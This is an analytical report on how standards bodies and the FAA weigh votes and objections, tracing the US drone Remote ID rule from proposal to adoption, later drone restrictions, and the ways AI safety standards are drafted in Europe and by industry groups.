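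The rules also deal with two ways of gaining extra votes. If a company retains a consultant to represent it on a committee, the consultant takes on the company's category and shares its vote. A trade association whose members are all producers counts as a producer. The consultant rule is stricter than the practice in JTC 21, where a consultant may keep a client's name secret.

Each voting interest has one official vote. A company with 30 people on a committee still has only one, as ASTM International told its members in a magazine article. But a subsidiary that operates almost independently can count as a separate interest, and ASTM's regulations give a corporation's research and marketing departments as examples. A large group of companies could therefore claim more than one vote, though the chair decides whether to allow it and other members may object.

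This kind of balance limits producers but doesn't guarantee a place for any other particular group. Railways that inspect their track with drones count as users, and so do police forces. A drone committee made up half of manufacturers and half of railways and police forces could satisfy the rule with nobody representing the people being filmed. The FAA's 2017 committee had no privacy organisation, but it would probably have passed ASTM's test because drone companies and their associations held less than a third of its seats.

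### What ASTM must do with a negative vote

ASTM's most distinctive rule is that a majority cannot simply outvote an objector. Suppose a member believes that a draft on drone identification reveals too much about where pilots are standing, and votes against it with written reasons. The regulations require the committee to consider that negative vote, whether or not the member has an official vote.

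The subcommittee must then deal with the objection at a meeting or in a further ballot. If it finds the objection persuasive, it takes the item off the ballot and reworks it. If it finds the objection unrelated to the item, it treats the objection as new business. To proceed despite a relevant objection, it must give reasons and pass a motion that the objection is "not persuasive" by a two-thirds majority of the official votes cast. If the motion fails, the item comes off the ballot.

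If the objection was made during the main committee's ballot, the main committee must confirm the subcommittee's decision, again by a two-thirds vote. An objector who loses both votes at meetings has 30 days to ask for a confirming ballot, which is a written ballot of the whole subcommittee. This helps anyone who could not afford to travel, since the people who attended the meeting may not have been typical of the membership. An objector can also appeal to the Committee on Standards, but only on the ground that the committee broke the rules in handling the objection, so the appeal cannot reopen an argument about privacy itself.

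The procedure has weaknesses. Members without an official vote can start the process by objecting, but only official voters can vote on whether an objection is persuasive. Ballots on objections have no minimum turnout. ASTM counts a withdrawn negative vote as a vote in favour unless the member asks to abstain, so an objector who gives up may add to the majority. If a subcommittee has already rejected an argument, its chair can recommend not considering it again.

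Members who miss three ballots in a row can lose their official vote, but they stay on the committee and can still file objections that it has to answer. Until 2004, ASTM removed them altogether. A small organisation could easily lose its vote this way, because a committee such as F38 covers many subjects besides identification.

ASTM passes statements from non-members to the responsible subcommittee for consideration, but these statements cannot affect the result of the ballot. An individual can gain the right to a formal decision on an objection by paying the annual membership fee.

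### Weighted votes and the double count in Europe

CEN and CENELEC count votes differently, and each JTC 21 project follows the rules of whichever organisation leads it. In CEN, a draft needs 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the combined population of the countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of countries plus 71% of votes weighted by a fixed scale. In both systems, a group of large countries can block a text that most countries support. Germany, France and Italy, for example, have more than 40% of the population of the European Economic Area (EEA), so in CEN they could together block most drafts that the European Commission has requested.

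For those requested drafts, staff count the votes twice, once for all members and once for the national bodies of EEA countries, which the rules call Blue-type members. The double count follows a 2022 amendment to EU law. CEN-CENELEC (2023) applied it to all decisions launched from 10 July 2023, so it covers the AI Act standards. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, a standard passes if the Blue-type members approve it, even when the full membership does not. If only the full membership approves it, the result is pending. The technical committee then has two weeks to suggest a way forward, and the matter goes to the Technical Board. If the board cannot agree, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

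Britain is outside the EEA, so its vote cannot decide whether an AI Act standard is adopted if the EEA countries have a settled view. British experts can still shape the text in working groups, where nobody counts votes. Someone on the British mirror committee who wants to influence a clause should therefore try to do so during drafting rather than rely on Britain's final vote.

The double count keeps countries outside the EEA from determining EU standards. It does not protect a minority inside a national delegation. For example, France's vote counts in full in both tallies no matter how divided the French mirror committee was.

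Before any of these votes, the committee's chair decides whether there is consensus. If there is doubt, the committee can settle it by a majority vote of its national members and record the opposition. The draft then goes to a 12-week public enquiry, which includes a vote, and normally to an eight-week formal vote. The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive and it has accepted no technical changes. While a draft is being voted on, members may not formally discuss it in official meetings or circulate positions through CEN-CENELEC's official systems. They can still telephone each other, which favours companies with colleagues in several countries.

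### What a national vote conceals

Each country casts a single vote at ISO, so a "yes" can hide sharp disagreement among that country's experts. The rules for forming a national position vary. In the United States, AAMI, which administers American advisory groups on medical device standards, requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, before a group can take a position on an ISO draft. Up to a third of those voting can therefore disagree with the position ISO receives. INCITS does the equivalent work for SC 42 under its own procedures.

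If every country's committee were the same size and used a two-thirds rule, a draft could meet both of ISO's conditions with the support of only half of all the experts. This would happen if three-quarters of the countries voted yes, each with the support of exactly two-thirds of its experts, and all the experts in the other countries were opposed (two-thirds of three-quarters is half). Real drafts probably have wider support, but nobody could tell from the published count.

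Conversely, a consumer group that wins over its national committee gains the country's whole vote, even if some committee members disagreed. National voting therefore favors groups that focus on a few countries with small committees, where a well-informed volunteer could have much more influence than among ASTM's official voters.

### The FAA committee's ballots in 2017

None of these rules applied to the committee the FAA convened in 2017. AOPA, the pilots' association, reported that the FAA would "consider" the recommendations when it wrote its rule. The recommendations needed no minimum level of support to influence the rule, and even unanimous support did not guarantee that they would.

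Members could concur with the final report, concur with exceptions, or not concur. The results were as follows.

| Response | Members | Share of all 74 | Share of the 62 who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurred | 34 | 46% | 55% |
| Concurred with exceptions | 20 | 27% | 32% |
| Did not concur | 8 | 11% | 13% |
| Did not respond | 12 | 16% | – |

Of the 74 members, 62 (84%) voted. Of those, 54 (87%) concurred, but only 34 did so without reservation.

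The members disagreed most about which drones should have to identify themselves, and the committee gave the FAA two options. The first would have covered drones that could fly between points without the pilot's direct control, and those that could fly more than 400 feet from the controller while sending back live pictures. The second would have exempted model aircraft. Neither would have covered a traditional radio-controlled aeroplane flown by hand and in sight of its owner. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2017) wrote that the report carved out model aircraft "explicitly, or by design".

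A member who wanted every drone to be identifiable therefore had no option to support. The Commercial Drone Alliance and nine other members filed a formal dissent against exempting model aircraft. They had a clear commercial reason. Delivery companies needed permission to fly over people and beyond the pilot's sight, and AOPA described the lack of identification as one of the biggest obstacles to such flights. If model aircraft were exempt, police who saw an unidentified drone over a crowd would not know whether it was exempt or breaking the rules, so security agencies would still have a reason to oppose those flights.

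The model flyers also had a reasonable case. A hand-flown model that stays over a club's field poses little risk to a crowd several miles away, yet its owner might have to fit a transmitter for the benefit of delivery companies. A vote on the whole report could not settle this dispute, because it showed only how many members were content with a package that also covered the available technologies, the needs of the police and who could see personal details.

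Hogan Lovells wrote that fewer than half of the committee's voting members affirmatively supported the section on which drones must comply. The firm probably counted 34 supporters out of all 74 members, since 34 is more than half of the 62 who voted. That count treats everyone who expressed an exception, and everyone who did not vote, as withholding support. The firm was arguing for broad coverage at the time, so it had a reason to prefer this count. But some members may have had exceptions only to other parts of the report, and some may not have voted simply because they were busy.

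The dissent provides firmer evidence. Ten members signed it, but only eight members did not concur with the report, so at least two of the signers must have concurred with exceptions or not voted. If all ten voted, between 10 and 28 of the 62 voters (16% to 45%) opposed the committee's approach to its main question, depending on what the other exceptions were about. The headline approval rate of 87% is compatible with either figure.

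### The same ballots under other rules

The exceptions would matter even more under the rules of a standards body. CEN and CENELEC require every formal vote to be unconditional. ASTM's members can attach comments to a "yes" but must vote "no" if they want the committee to resolve an objection formally. The 20 members who concurred with exceptions would have had to choose between "yes" and "no". The next table applies each rule to the committee and shows the result if all 20 had voted the same way.

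| Rule | If the 20 voted yes (54 to 8) | If the 20 voted no (34 to 28) |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM subcommittee: two-thirds | Passes with 87% | Fails with 55% |
| ASTM main committee: 90% | Fails by two votes | Fails |
| ISO/IEC: two-thirds, and at most a quarter against | Passes, with 13% against | Fails, with 45% against |
| CEN: 55% of votes, ignoring population | Passes | Fails by one vote |
| ICAO Council: two-thirds of all members | Passes with 73% of the 74 | Fails with 46% |

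This exercise is hypothetical. The committee's members were not countries, some companies had more than one seat, and members might have voted differently in a binding vote. Even so, four of the five results depend entirely on what the 20 would have done. ASTM's main committee rule is the only one under which the report would have failed both times, because even the generous count was two votes short of the required 56.

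ASTM would also have had to deal with the dissent separately. A motion to find it not persuasive would have needed 42 of the 62 votes, so the 34 members who had no reservations would have needed at least eight of the 20 to join them. If 13 or more of the 20 had agreed with the eight members who did not concur, the committee would have had to take the report back and change it. Either way, there would have been a recorded vote on whether to exempt model aircraft, and the FAA would have known how many of its advisers supported the idea.

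The FAA's system had some merits. The committee had a tight deadline, and requiring it to resolve every objection could have left the agency with no advice. Letting members concur with exceptions also gave more information than a plain "yes" or "no" to anyone who read the exceptions as well as the totals. Advice does not need to settle on a single answer, as a standard does. The FAA could consider both options and the dissent and choose for itself, but a drone manufacturer cannot follow two versions of the same requirement.

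### The 2015 registration task force

An earlier FAA committee's report led to a dispute over whether dissent had been left out. In 2015 a task force advised the FAA on registering drones, and the agency issued a registration rule that December. The FAA said no one on the task force had dissented, but the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a member, said that it had disagreed and that its dissent had been kept out of the report.

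The two accounts can be partly reconciled. If the task force was looking for general agreement, its leaders may have thought that one unhappy member did not count as dissent. ISO and IEC leave a similar judgement to their committee leaders. But "no dissent" is a stronger claim than "consensus", because a body can have consensus with a known objector. If the academy's account is right, the FAA's description was wrong however broad the agreement was.

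The difference mattered to members of the academy, the model flyers' association. Anyone who read that it had taken part and that nobody had dissented would reasonably conclude that it had accepted the result. An organisation in that position might have been better off staying away, since its name appeared in the report without its objection. By 2017 the FAA's identification committee was recording ballots and dissents, which made the same misunderstanding less likely, although a reader who saw only the 87% figure would still have missed a good deal.

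### Which rules help a small organisation on an AI committee

A small organisation has little staff time, so the most useful rules are those that let one good written objection achieve as much as attending many meetings. ASTM's duty to resolve negative votes is one such rule. Writing the objection might take a day or two, and the committee can then reject it only if two-thirds of its voters agree, and must give reasons. The limit of one vote for each interest also helps, because it stops a large company from gaining votes by sending more people. The right to appeal is less useful, since it covers only procedure and the objector must know the rules well enough to show that someone broke them.

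SC 42 is at the other extreme. A group concerned about AI safety might need a dozen countries to vote against a draft to defeat it, and each country has its own committee, membership fee and timetable. Most charities, unlike multinationals, lack the staff to take part in that many committees. A charity's comments may still persuade the working group, but the rules don't provide for a vote on whether its objection was persuasive.

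The position is slightly better in JTC 21. Anyone whose national body accepts public comments can respond to the enquiry, and the committee must decide what to do about each comment. If it meets to discuss the comments, it must make it as easy as possible for commenters to take part, for example online. A children's rights group that finds a fault in a draft can therefore get an answer without attending meetings for years. However, the committee can reject the comment without a two-thirds vote, and if the group's country then votes in favour, the count will not include the objection.

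The INCITS project on frontier AI would probably come closest to ASTM's system, because ANSI sets the basic requirements for both. INCITS must respond to objections in writing and show unresolved ones to the voters so that they can change their votes. Under ANSI's traditional test of balance, no interest category should have more than a third of the votes on a safety-related standard, compared with half on others. AI developers could therefore hold no more than a third of the votes if INCITS treats the management of biological and cyber risks as a safety subject, but nearly half if it treats the standard as a general management framework. A safety organisation that joins the project early should ask which limit applies and how INCITS classifies firms that both build AI and buy it from others.

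Voting rules that protect minorities can also benefit companies. At ASTM, producers may hold up to half the official votes, and just over a tenth of the votes cast can stop a draft in the main committee. With 62 voters, seven manufacturers could block a draft over a good test that they thought too expensive, using the same rule that helps a privacy group resist a bad clause. They would have to explain their objections in writing, but the 90% threshold would still apply even if the committee found those objections unpersuasive.

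A small organisation can therefore stop a clause more easily than it can add one. This helps an organisation that wants to keep a permanent identifier out of a drone's radio message. It is less help to one that wants frontier developers to accept independent testing, because that takes a new requirement, which most of the votes must support. If the committee fails to agree, the developers can keep using their own methods unless a law requires otherwise.

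## How the US drone identification rule changed between proposal and adoption

In December 2019 the FAA proposed that most drones in American airspace report their identity and position over the internet. The final rule, issued about a year later, required only a local radio broadcast. Several large companies had wanted the internet service, and the FAA had asked some of them to help design it. Many objectors had never sat on an FAA committee.

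| Date | Step | Broadcast Remote ID | Network Remote ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2019 | ASTM approves F3411-19 | Included | Included |
| 31 December 2019 | FAA publishes its proposal | Required for "standard" drones | Required for "standard" and "limited" drones |
| 15 January 2021 | FAA publishes the final rule | Required | Dropped |
| August 2022 | FAA accepts F3586-22 | Required, by Bluetooth 5 or Wi-Fi Beacon | Left out |
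| 16 September 2022 | Manufacturers must comply | Required in most new drones | No requirement |
| 16 September 2023 | Operators must comply | Required for most flights | No requirement |

### What the FAA proposed in 2019

ASTM's F3411-19 left regulators to choose between the broadcast and network methods. The FAA's 2017 committee had not agreed on a single method either, according to the agency's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which contains the final rule and the reasons for it. Industry members had suggested an internet service to complement a radio "license plate". The FAA then proposed both methods to try to balance everyone's interests.

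Under the proposal, a "standard" drone would have broadcast its data by radio and, whenever the internet was available, also sent the data to a service company. Without a connection, the pilot could still take off as long as the broadcast worked. A "limited" drone would have used only the internet, and would have had to stay within 400 feet and in the pilot's sight, and land if it lost its connection. Drones with no Remote ID could fly only in certain fixed areas. An internet connection would have become a normal part of flying for most pilots. Pillard, who wrote the appeals court's opinion on the rule, described the proposal as relying mainly on the internet.

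A broadcast leaves no record unless someone nearby saves it. Under the proposal, service companies would have kept each flight's data for six months, so police could have looked up a flight after it ended. Many commenters objected to this data being stored.

### Who would have paid and who would have earned

The FAA planned to sign no-cost contracts with the service companies, which would have earned their money from subscriptions or from selling pilots other services. The FAA already had a similar arrangement with companies that process requests to fly near airports. Mobile phone companies also stood to gain, because a drone that connects directly to the internet needs a data plan.

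Pilots would have borne much of the cost. Commenters told the FAA that adding a drone to a mobile data plan generally cost $30 to $70 a month, and one drone services company expected its mobile bill to rise by $360 to $500 a month. Pillard cites an FAA survey in which recreational pilots flew an average of about 94 minutes a month. At $30 a month, such a pilot would have paid roughly $19 per hour of flight for mobile data, not counting any subscription fee. Pilots who controlled their drones with a phone might already have had a suitable data plan, but some used tablets or controllers that had no mobile connection.

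With Broadcast Remote ID, most of the cost comes when someone buys the equipment. A manufacturer builds in the transmitter, or an owner attaches a separate broadcast module to an older drone. There is no monthly fee, so service companies get no regular income from it. Police need a receiver within range of the drone, so a city that wants to monitor a large area has to install several.

The FAA estimated the final rule's net cost at about $227 million over ten years, compared with $582 million for the proposal (both at a 3% discount rate). Dropping the internet requirement accounted for only part of the saving. The final rule also let owners add modules to existing drones, so fewer of them would become obsolete.

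### What the commenters wanted

Many of the 53,000 comments came from individuals who said they flew for recreation. In its explanation, the FAA attributes views to "many" or "some" commenters without counting how many supported or opposed the internet requirement. The total therefore shows how much attention the proposal attracted, but not the size of any majority.

The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association doubted that companies would provide adequate service in thinly populated areas, and suggested that the FAA run a service itself in some places. Zipline, a drone delivery company, and Alabama's transport department said that in an emergency, a drone might have to connect because the internet was available, even if its connection to the service company was too unreliable to fly with.

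Medina County's emergency management office feared that one cyberattack on the service companies could ground hundreds or thousands of drones, including those doing public safety work. The European regulator, EASA, pointed out that the EU required broadcast identification and left network identification optional, so a drone built for Europe might not meet the American rule.

AirMap, AT&T, Qualcomm and two mobile industry associations supported Network Remote ID. They said it could encrypt data and verify a drone's identity more reliably, and that people could use it from far away. Amazon Prime Air, Verizon and its drone subsidiary Skyward added that hills, interference and limited transmitter power reduce the range of a broadcast.

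Both supporters and opponents of compulsory network reporting appealed to privacy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed making pilots report to service companies and thought a broadcast was enough for security and public awareness. AirMap argued that a network could show police more than it showed the public, and would stop strangers from collecting data from broadcasts. They were worried about different people seeing a pilot's flights. A network reveals the flights to a company and whoever can get data from it, while a broadcast reveals them to anyone nearby with a suitable phone.

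Comments also changed smaller technical details. The FAA had proposed that a drone report its controller's altitude as measured by air pressure, the normal method in aviation. Commenters explained that controllers rarely have pressure sensors, but the phones that many hobbyists use as controllers have GPS. The FAA switched to altitude measured by GPS. A hobbyist who knew the equipment could have made this point in a short letter, without joining a committee.

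### Why the FAA dropped the internet requirement

The FAA said the main difficulty with network identification was its reliance on Wi-Fi or mobile coverage. Remote places often have no signal, yet they are among the safest places to fly because few people live there. Even where coverage on the ground is good, a drone may get a poor signal because mobile masts direct their signals downwards. The FAA also reasoned that a failed broadcast points to faulty equipment, while a pilot may have no control over a lost internet connection.

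The agency accepted the complaints about the cost of upgrades, data plans and subscriptions. It also judged broadcast less vulnerable to widespread failure, because broadcast does not depend on service companies that an attacker could overwhelm. Some police agencies had also said they could rely on broadcast for the time being, which weakened the case for running two systems.

The FAA admitted that it had not foreseen many of these problems. Service companies would have had to meet requirements beyond existing industry standards, and commenters complained that there was no standardised interface for the network connection. F3411-19 did describe how service companies find and exchange one another's data, so the missing interface was probably the one between a drone and its own service company.

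These reasons explain why the FAA stopped requiring a network connection. They are less convincing as reasons for rejecting some commenters' proposal to let operators use a network instead of a broadcast, since a delivery company in a well-connected city could have paid for its own connection. The FAA rejected that proposal because it wanted the public always to be able to read the data.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, called the exclusion of network remote ID a missed opportunity for a "flexible, technology-neutral approach", according to the AIAA's *FAA UAS Rules Excludes Network Remote ID* (2021). Wing also opposed the decision (Reichmann, *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules*, 2021). Delivery companies had reason for concern, since someone who records their drones' broadcasts could work out where customers live. But if operators had been free to choose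 between broadcast and network identification, a bystander without an internet connection could have identified only some drones.

### The Cohort

Early in 2020, while the public could still comment on the proposal, the FAA convened a group of companies known as the Cohort to help it work out the technical requirements for service companies' contracts. The eight members were Airbus, AirMap, Amazon, Intel, OneSky, Skyward, T-Mobile and Wing. Several hoped to sell network services or use them for deliveries, and T-Mobile ran a mobile network. Intel employed Gabriel Cox, who led ASTM's Remote ID work group.

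The FAA did not put the details of the Cohort's meetings on the public record. The ground rules prohibited members from discussing the proposed rule, and those who wanted to comment on it had to do so publicly like everyone else. This ban must have been hard to follow, because a group designing a service will notice if the service is impractical.

The Cohort raised problems with the requirement, including how to write specifications that would let different companies' systems work together when manufacturers had not yet designed drones with Remote ID. The FAA mentioned this problem when it explained why it had dropped the requirement. Members may have been hoping for easier contract terms or more time, but the market they were preparing for disappeared. Without minutes, outsiders cannot tell which members raised the problems or what they wanted the FAA to do about them.

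### The court's reasoning in *Brennan v. Dickson*

Tyler Brennan, the drone retailer who challenged the final rule, argued that the FAA had relied on undisclosed contacts with the Cohort. Pillard rejected this argument mainly because the Cohort had advised on a system that the FAA then abandoned. Brennan had opposed that system, so it was hard to see how the meetings had harmed him. The court also found that the FAA had documented the network's problems from other evidence, including public comments by some of the Cohort's members.

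The FAA gives the Cohort a somewhat larger role, listing the group's findings among its reasons for the change. The court did not have to decide how much those findings mattered, because Brennan had to show that the meetings materially influenced the rule and could not. If the FAA had kept the network requirement and based its details on the Cohort's advice, a similar challenge would have been much stronger. The ruling therefore offers only weak support for holding private technical meetings when the agency adopts the advice.

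Brennan also complained about two other contacts. One was the FAA's work with NASA on drone traffic management, which the court treated as a separate project. The other was a Remote ID demonstration at the FBI Academy that the final rule did not mention. Brennan had learned of a question-and-answer session there through a freedom of information request, but did not show that the session affected the rule.

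The court found that the FAA had met its duty to consult RTCA and NIST, because RTCA had been a member of the 2017 committee and NIST had been an observer. Brennan objected that the committee had never discussed the fixed flying areas that later appeared in the rule. The court replied that Congress had not required RTCA or NIST to give a view on every part of the rule. An agency can therefore meet a duty to consult and still add something important that its advisers never considered.

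The privacy claim failed partly because of the change from network to broadcast. Brennan compared Remote ID to cases in which police had tracked suspects' phones or cars for days or weeks. Pillard answered that a drone transmits only during a flight, and that by Brennan's estimate the signal reaches about a mile. A broadcast contains a serial number but no name, and under the rule only the FAA may match that number to the owner's registration. The court also noted that the FAA had abandoned the proposal for companies to log flights and had no plans to collect the broadcasts itself.

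A network rule with six months of stored data would have been harder to defend on these grounds. Opponents of the network rule helped the FAA win a case that one of them later brought against it. But broadcasting does not entirely prevent long-term tracking, since a police force or company could install its own receivers and save the data.

### Fixed flying areas

Pilots may fly drones without Remote ID in an FAA-recognized identification area as long as they keep the drone in sight. The FAA accepts requests for these areas only from community-based organisations that it recognises, such as model aircraft associations, and from educational institutions, including primary schools and universities. Educators had asked the FAA to exempt their flights. It refused, but added educational institutions to the groups that may request an area.

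Brennan wanted homeowners and local parks to be able to apply too. The court found that the FAA had considered many comments about this before deciding against it. Brennan also said commenters had warned that the rule breached the First Amendment by making people associate with a sponsoring organisation to use public airspace. The court dismissed constitutional objections of this kind as frivolous, concerned with future uses of the rule, or both.

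As a result, a club can get an area for its field, but someone who flies alone over their own farm cannot. That person has to fit a broadcast module, buy a drone with Remote ID or travel to an approved site. The rule doesn't cover recreational drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. Many people who fly alone are also hard to represent on a committee, and under this rule they have no organisation to get an area for them.

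### What each group wanted and got

The FAA also dropped its proposal to require a separate registration number for every drone, including those flown for recreation. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021) lists this decision among the major changes. A hobbyist with ten model aircraft can still register once and put the same number on all of them.

Traditional aviation also had a stake in the decision. Airport executives had worried that the price of an internet connection would discourage people from complying, according to the AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*. The FAA also prohibited most drones from using ADS-B Out, which crewed aircraft use to broadcast their positions, because large numbers of drones could overload its frequencies.

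| Group | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| DJI | A better option for simpler drones; it considered the network-only "limited" class virtually useless | The FAA scrapped the "limited" class and required broadcast only |
| Network service firms, such as AirMap and Skyward | A role for Network Remote ID where the internet was available | No required network, though firms may set up voluntary ones |
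| Delivery companies | Amazon wanted location data encrypted; Wing wanted a network option and limits on access to stored data | A broadcast that anyone nearby can read, with no network option and no required store of flight data |
| Police | A way to identify drones and find their pilots; some accepted broadcast for the time being | The positions of the drone and its controller or take-off point, but no owner's name without the FAA's help |
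| Traditional aviation | Affordable identification and protection for ADS-B | No internet costs, and a ban on ADS-B Out for most drones |
| Model flyers | No compulsory internet connection or subscription | Both wishes, plus club sites and a single registration, but Remote ID is compulsory elsewhere |
| Home builders | A practical way to equip drones that could not connect to the internet | An exemption from the production rules, and permission to fly outside fixed areas with a module |
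| Privacy advocates | The ACLU opposed compulsory reports to service companies; EPIC wanted live public access to identification | Both wishes, though strangers can also see where a pilot is standing |

The two privacy groups' wishes were compatible, although the ACLU was defending people who fly drones and EPIC was more concerned with people on the ground. EPIC had been asking for public broadcasts since 2015, according to its *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021). Neither organisation sat on the 2017 committee, yet the final rule suited both of them better than the proposal had.

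Access to the FAA therefore did not determine who influenced the rule. The Cohort's members met privately with the agency's staff while it was considering the rule, but those who wanted a network did not get one. Hobbyists and the ACLU, who had no such meetings, got the requirement they disliked most removed.

Nobody can say how much the public comments contributed to the companies' defeat, because other factors also favored the cheaper method. Some police forces accepted that method, Europe already required it, and the Cohort itself had found problems with the alternative. DJI, which had a seat on the 2017 committee, was also on the winning side.

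The hobbyists did less well when they disagreed with the police and security agencies. In 2018 Congress largely removed the legal protection that had strengthened their position on the 2017 committee. That change in the law, rather than any decision by a standards committee, left them little chance of avoiding identification outside the fixed areas. By the time the FAA wrote its proposal, they could still argue about how their aircraft would identify themselves.

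### Putting the rule into practice

Under the final rule, a standard drone transmits its identifier, position, altitude and speed, the position and altitude of its controller, the time, and any emergency. A separate module transmits less, and it gives the take-off point instead of the controller's current location because a module attached to an old drone may have no way to locate the pilot. A pilot who uses a module must keep the drone in sight.

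Some pilots still had trouble complying after the change to broadcast. They had until 16 September 2023, a year longer than manufacturers, but some could not find a module by then and others were waiting for the FAA to approve a fixed area. The agency gave them leeway on enforcement until 16 March 2024.

ASTM kept the network method in the 2022 edition of F3411, so other countries can require it even though the United States does not. The companies that helped develop it lost a guaranteed American market, though the design remained published. The FAA said they were free to build voluntary networks and that the agency might revisit the subject as drones began to fly longer distances.

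### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA has since returned to the issue in a proposed rule (Part 108) for flights beyond visual line of sight. Delivery companies need such flights to be routine because few customers live within sight of a warehouse, but the companies currently depend on waivers and exemptions. The proposal would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

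As with Remote ID, industry standards would supply much of the detail as means of compliance, and ASTM and similar bodies would likely write them. The arguments over participation and voting in those committees will therefore matter for much larger aircraft than the camera drones that prompted Remote ID.

*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, says a companion proposal, Part 146, would create certificates for "automated data service providers", companies that would exchange data to help keep drones apart. Their job would differ from that of the service suppliers in the 2019 proposal, but some of the same firms could do both. Network companies that lost in 2021 may therefore still gain a regulated market by serving commercial fleets, which can afford their services more easily than hobbyists can.

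Private pilots have more reason to object this time. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position by ADS-B Out or an approved alternative would have to give way to drones. This would not apply near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. An owner of an old aircraft without such equipment would have to buy it or watch for drones that are hard to see, so part of the burden of avoiding collisions would move from drone operators to private pilots.

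The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026, in a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December 2026.

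The FAA dropped the proposed network requirement from its final rule in 2021, so the Part 108 rule it adopts may also differ from the proposal. The right-of-way provision is the most likely to change, because the agency asked for a second round of comments on it.

### US restrictions on DJI

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, took part in almost every stage of the American work on Remote ID. It sat on the FAA's 2017 committee, demonstrated its technology to ASTM's drone committee and commented on the proposed rule. It now cannot bring most new models to the American market, for reasons unrelated to whether they comply with Remote ID.

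The restriction comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it cannot authorise anything on that list. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. The FCC based this step on a security finding, included in its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), that foreign-made drones could collect sensitive data, give outsiders remote access or stop working after a software update.

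The list does not stop people from flying drones they already own. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), companies may also keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before the change, but need a new authorisation for any new model or variant. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt products they consider safe. The rule applies by place of manufacture, so it also covers drones that American companies make abroad. The law firm Pillsbury says DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel face further restrictions because the defence act for 2025 names them.

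The government made this decision very differently from the Remote ID rule. Officials from several agencies, convened by the White House, sent their finding to the FCC on 21 December. The FCC published the new list the next day and said that the law gave it no discretion to refuse. The FAA had spent about a year on the Remote ID rule after publishing its proposal, and had explained in detail how it responded to the comments.

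The FCC has since relaxed the restrictions for some products and proposed tightening them for others. In June 2026 it allowed imports of new Chinese toy drones after the Pentagon judged them too simple to pose a security risk (Shepardson, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*, 2026). In July it tentatively decided to ban imports of some foreign drones that it considers military-grade, including models with infrared technology. It also extended exemptions for some drones and components from outside China until January 2028 (ChinaTechNews.com, *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*, 2026).

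An FCC proposal that was open for comment until 2 September would go further and cover models the commission had already approved. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reports that it would cover DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying systems. Farmers, surveyors and rescue teams use such equipment, so they could lose a source of new drones though they had no part in the original dispute.

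DJI is contesting the restrictions in court. It sued over the FCC's import ban in February 2026. In a separate case, an appeals court ordered a lower court in August to reconsider DJI's inclusion on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the lower court had been wrong to rely only on the unclassified record. The appeals court noted that the government had given no public reason for believing that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. If the reasons are classified, DJI's customers and the public may be unable to judge them even after the case ends.

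None of this required a vote by a standards committee. Under ASTM's rules, members would have had to consider a written objection from DJI, but those rules do not apply to the FCC's list. The listing does not prevent DJI from joining an ASTM committee or voting there. But the company has less reason to send engineers if it cannot sell what they design, and the committee could lose people who understand the behavior of many drones already flying in the United States.

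## How AI safety rules are drafted outside the full consensus procedure

A European standard normally goes through open working groups, a public enquiry and a formal vote. Some AI safety rules are drafted without one or more of these steps. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure for the AI Act standards that were furthest behind. The European Commission had already asked independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies also write guidance and specifications through the Frontier Model Forum and, since June 2026, the Appia Foundation. The foundation is a membership organisation that aims to turn existing standards into criteria an assessor can check.

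| Route | Who writes the text | Who can object | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 measures | A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 | Anyone can comment in the enquiry; national bodies can vote against a whole draft | Most of the requested standards were still drafts in July 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs | Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, without a vote | Final code in July 2025 |
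| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum and its member companies | Outsiders can write to the Forum | Technical reports on safety frameworks |
| Appia Foundation | Member organisations | Members, in working groups | A white paper, with specifications to follow |

### The October 2025 measures at CEN and CENELEC

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures, aiming to make the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to public enquiry as usual. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with the comments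 in the next edition, which it would begin preparing straight after publication.

The ordinary rules already let a committee skip the formal vote if it has accepted no technical changes since the enquiry. Under the October measures, the committee postpones dealing with all the comments, so it has no changes to accept.

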